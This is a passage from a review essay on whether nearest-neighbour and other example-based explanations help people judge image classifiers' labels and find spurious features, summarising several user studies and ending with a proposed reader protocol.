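On the bird images, participants who saw neighbours rejected 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% for those without an explanation. They also accepted more of the right labels, about 96% compared with 90%. Neighbours seem to have made people more willing to accept any label, probably because the closest images in the predicted class look like the test photograph whether or not the label is right.

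Nguyen and colleagues also built two classifiers that compare images patch by patch, and drew boxes around the five pairs of patches that counted most. The better classifier raised accuracy on birds to 69.72%, and its users rejected 53% of the wrong labels. The researchers suggest that people may have grown suspicious when a box fell on the background. That would be close to noticing a spurious feature, but nobody asked the participants if they had. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

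The paper also includes an example that suits nearest-neighbour explanations well. The voting classifier labelled an ibex (a wild goat) as a parachute, and the neighbours were parachutes against blue sky and clouds, like the sky behind the ibex. Anyone can see that the label is wrong, and the sky is an obvious possible cause.

In a third study, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, changed which classes the neighbours came from. They gave 33 participants five training images from the predicted class. Another 27 saw one image from each of the five classes that the classifier considered most likely. The participants again judged labels for birds, half of them wrong:

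| | Five images from the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | **90.99%** | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | **49.31%** |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | **64.58%** |

Participants who saw several classes were more cautious, but they were also better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. They accepted correct labels 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 13 points for the other group. This supports searching beyond the predicted class. For the Obama photograph, showing a rugby player beside the basketball players could have shown how similar the two classes were in the features the network used.

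Letting people direct the classifier did little to improve their accuracy. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always …* (2024), 18 machine learning experts used patch comparisons to judge whether a classifier's bird labels were correct. Those who could choose which patches the classifier used, and see its new prediction, were right 73.57% of the time, compared with 72.68% for those given a fixed explanation.

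Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether typical images help non-experts judge a model's predictions better than close ones do. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each digit came with the network's label and three training examples from the predicted class. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw the examples closest to the class's average appearance, compared only in the regions that most affected the network's classification.

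Participants shown typical examples judged 70% of the labels correctly and took about 13 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 16 seconds for those shown nearest neighbours. Typical examples helped most with wrong labels, because a misread digit looks out of place next to typical ones. The two groups rated the explanations as equally helpful, so people's ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

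Typical examples would be less useful for explaining a particular mistake. In Ford and Keane's formula, the ranking depends on the class and not on the test image, so every digit labelled "4" would get the same three examples. Typical snowploughs would make it clear that the van in a blizzard was mislabelled, but a van on a beach that was also labelled "snowplough" would get the same examples.

### Rating networks with a planted artefact

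Adebayo and colleagues came closer to testing whether people find spurious features. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate networks that classify dog breeds. The researchers had trained some of these networks to depend on a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend deploying each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

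The researchers told one group that the networks might depend on such artefacts and told the other group nothing. Within each group, participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, as a control, only the predictions. SmoothGrad is a heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV scores how sensitive a class is to a named concept. The third kind showed the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These were the median ratings:

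| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who didn't know about the artefacts did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the three explanation methods. Each method lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Among participants who knew about the artefacts, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty networks.

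People shown the influential images gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions. The images made them less enthusiastic about a network, but did worst at helping them tell a sound one from a faulty one.

Adebayo and colleagues ranked these training images with influence functions, not by distance in a hidden layer as a nearest-neighbour search would. To save computation, they calculated the influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network from its compressed representations. The ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about nearest neighbours. Both methods show people a few training images and leave them to spot what matters, so people may well have the same difficulty with neighbours, but someone would have to repeat the study with neighbours to find out.

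Deployment ratings are also an imprecise measure of what people noticed. In pilot studies, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that participants considered a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may have seen the tag in every influential image and still rated the network 3. The informed control group gave the faulty networks a higher median rating than the sound ones, so a difference of one point means little by itself.

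The same paper also reports a test without participants. When the test image contained the artefact, a faulty network ranked more training images with the artefact near the top than a sound network did. When the test image lacked it, the researchers could not tell the two networks' rankings apart by the training images' classes. Someone who examines only untagged dogs may therefore see no sign that the network depends on the tag.

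Even when the similar images all come from the correct class, the network may still be relying on a spurious feature. In faulty networks, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class rose when the artefact was present. This would be expected if the tag appears in only one class, because images matched by their tag would also share a class.

### Why neighbours can help with one task and not the other

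The first study's results for neighbours are compatible with Adebayo's results for influential images because the participants had different tasks. A person can reject "lorikeet" just by seeing that the bird in the photograph looks different from the birds in the neighbours, without knowing why the network made the mistake.

A person may have to question a correct prediction to discover that a network depends on a tag. Suppose the network labels a tagged beagle "beagle", and all the neighbours are tagged beagles. Someone checking the label will compare the dogs, find that they match, and move on. They can see the tag, but they have no reason to look at it for this task. If the spurious feature is a background blur, there may be no distinct object to notice.

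Neighbours that closely resemble an image in background and pose can make a wrong label more convincing, as they did with the birds, but that resemblance is also the evidence someone needs to find a spurious feature. A method that improves label checking, such as Ford and Keane's typical examples, could therefore make spurious features harder to find.

Even without seeing its neighbours, people can tell that "basketball" is the wrong label for the Obama photograph. The neighbours were useful because Papernot and McDaniel asked what else the pictures had in common, and they already knew Stock and Cisse's explanation when they asked. No study has tested whether people without that knowledge would first pick out skin colour, the ball or the white clothing.

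### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo's paper with a different measure. They asked how much information an explanation contains about whether the network relies on an artefact, even if people can't see it. To measure this, they replaced the human reader with a classifier:

1. For each artefact, train 100 networks that depend on it and 100 that don't.
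2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 means guessing.

The networks identified simple shapes in two sets of computer-generated images. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The influential images came from a method that tracks gradients during training, so they were not nearest neighbours either.

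| Images and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.799 | **0.887** | 0.715 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.831 | **0.881** | 0.707 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.717 | **0.795** | 0.744 |
| 3D scenes, square | **1.00** | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3D scenes, stripe | **0.996** | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3D scenes, noise | **0.987** | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every kind of explanation did better than guessing, even for images that lacked the artefact and came from classes unrelated to it, where a person would see no sign of a problem. For flat shapes and the square, influential images scored 0.860 on these cases.

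Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a good deal of information about spurious features, often in a form that people can't perceive. However, they did not run a trial with people, and their classifier had a large advantage over any human reader because it learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which depended on the same artefact used in the test. The artefact was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. A company that has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it can't train such a classifier.

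Their criticism of Adebayo's automatic measures is stronger. One of those measures should be high only if a heatmap marks the artefact, but they found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. This criticism doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants, which don't depend on the automatic measures. Together, the two papers suggest that the explanations contain the information but that people need help to extract it.

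### Plain example images as a baseline

People can also look for spurious features without any special explanation, by comparing images with the classifier's predictions. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works, using images they created of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also partly correlated with the type of animal, while background and posture were not.

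The researchers knew what the network relied on because they could change one property at a time. Changing the legs flipped 42% of its predictions, changing the colour 7%, and changing the block shape 4%. Changing the background flipped almost 3%, but in no consistent direction.

They randomly assigned 240 people to one of three explanations and kept 192 after excluding poor answers. The baseline was a grid of 50 random images in five columns, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. The second explanation was a set of generated edits that gradually changed each picture from one animal to the other. The third highlighted regions linked to automatically discovered concepts. Participants then said whether each of five properties was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50%:

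| Property | Image grid | Generated edits | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | **100.0%** | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | **82.3%** | 32.2% |
| Block shape | **93.0%** | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | **95.8%** | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | **71.0%** | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | **84.5%** | 32.2% |

The plain grid did about as well overall as the edits, and far better than the concepts. But it was poor at revealing colour, the stronger of the two spurious features. Of the 71 participants who used the grid, 59.2% got colour right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, and only 49% did in an earlier test. The edits were better for colour, but they changed the background very slightly. Twelve participants noticed this and wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

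Participants' written answers help explain why they missed the colour bias. Many expected a relevant feature to appear in every picture. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, while others who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with exceptions. The same mistake is easy to make with nearest neighbours, because a classifier may still rely on snow even if three of ten neighbouring images show snowploughs on dry asphalt.

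The grid shows random images rather than those closest to a particular picture, so it is not a nearest-neighbour explanation. It has an advantage over a row from one class because it shows both classes and the cases in between. It also takes no more work than a search for neighbours, so anyone who claims that neighbours reveal spurious features should show that neighbours work better than a grid. In this study, though, the researchers named the five properties, and someone who has to think of colour unprompted would probably find it less often.

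### Language models as readers

Several recent systems use a language model to do part of the inspection that a person would otherwise do. The system by Parent and colleagues, which compares captions of a model's top-ranked images with captions of the whole collection, is the most similar to inspecting nearest neighbours.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a language model that also runs experiments. Its instructions are to write several hypotheses about what biases a classifier, test them on images with a set of programs, and revise the list based on the images and confidence scores. The instructions include settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle as things to consider, much like a checklist for human readers.

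*DEXTER* (2025) combines generated images with written explanations of what a classifier relies on. For ImageNet's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features it displayed included a sled. The researchers asked 100 online workers whether the generated images matched the regions that the classifier attended to. The workers answered "none" less often for DEXTER than for an earlier method. Matching a picture to a highlighted region is easier than discovering a spurious feature, so this result doesn't show that the workers would have noticed that the sled was missing.

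None of these systems gives a language model a row of nearest neighbours and compares its answers with people's. That experiment would be simple, and it should include rows of random images from the same class.

People may also notice a shared feature but misjudge it. *When more precision is worse* (2026) concerns explanations that, like nearest neighbours, show other images that activate a classifier's neurons in the same way. It cites an earlier study by Müller, which suggests that people want a model to represent scenes as precisely as possible and overlook that this may make it less robust. Someone with this preference could see ten neighbours with the same snow, sky and camera angle and take the close match as a sign that the model is good.

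### Working rules for readers

No study has tested a full procedure for finding spurious features with hidden-layer neighbours, but the experiments above support a few rules. These rules matter most when the network's prediction is correct and nothing looks wrong.

Readers should write down what they see before anyone tells them which feature is suspected, because a warning can make people doubt a sound network. In Adebayo's study, the warning about artefacts lowered the median rating of sound networks from 4 to 3, both for TCAV users and for people without an explanation. Five readers independently listing "ball in the air" for the neighbours of the Obama photograph is better evidence than five agreeing with a colleague who has just pointed it out. Uninformed readers also miss a lot, so once they have handed in their lists, they can look again with the suspicion in mind, but the two sets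 of answers should stay separate.

The test images must contain the suspected feature, such as the hospital tag or snow. For snow, they should show vehicles in snow, including snowploughs that the network labels correctly. It also helps to search with the same picture before and after adding the feature. If pasting a tag onto an untagged picture of a dog brings in several tagged neighbours, the tag affects which images the network treats as similar.

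A tag shared by the neighbours may still have no effect on the predictions, so readers also need neighbours from a second network that is known not to use the tag. One way to get such a network is to train the same design on images in which the tag is equally common in every class, then add and remove tags to check that its predictions stay the same. If both networks return mostly tagged neighbours, the tags are weak evidence about the first network. If eight in ten neighbours have a tag in the first network and two in ten in the second, the case for testing the first network's predictions with edited images is much stronger.

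These rules fit together in one experiment:

1. Choose 20 test images with the suspected feature, and retrieve ten neighbours for each from both networks. Use the same layer, distance measure and pool of training images.
2. Search all classes, or show neighbours from several likely classes, so that readers can compare them.
3. Show the rows in random order without saying which network they came from. Mix in some rows of random images from the same classes.
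4. Ask readers to list the features shared by most of the pictures, and tell them that a relevant feature need not appear in every one.
5. Collect the lists, then name the suspected feature. Show the two rows for each test image side by side and ask which network relies more on that feature.

A reader who guesses in the last step will get about 10 of 20 right, and has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. The earlier lists show whether readers would have found the feature without help, and the random rows show how often they name it when the pictures are chosen without the network.
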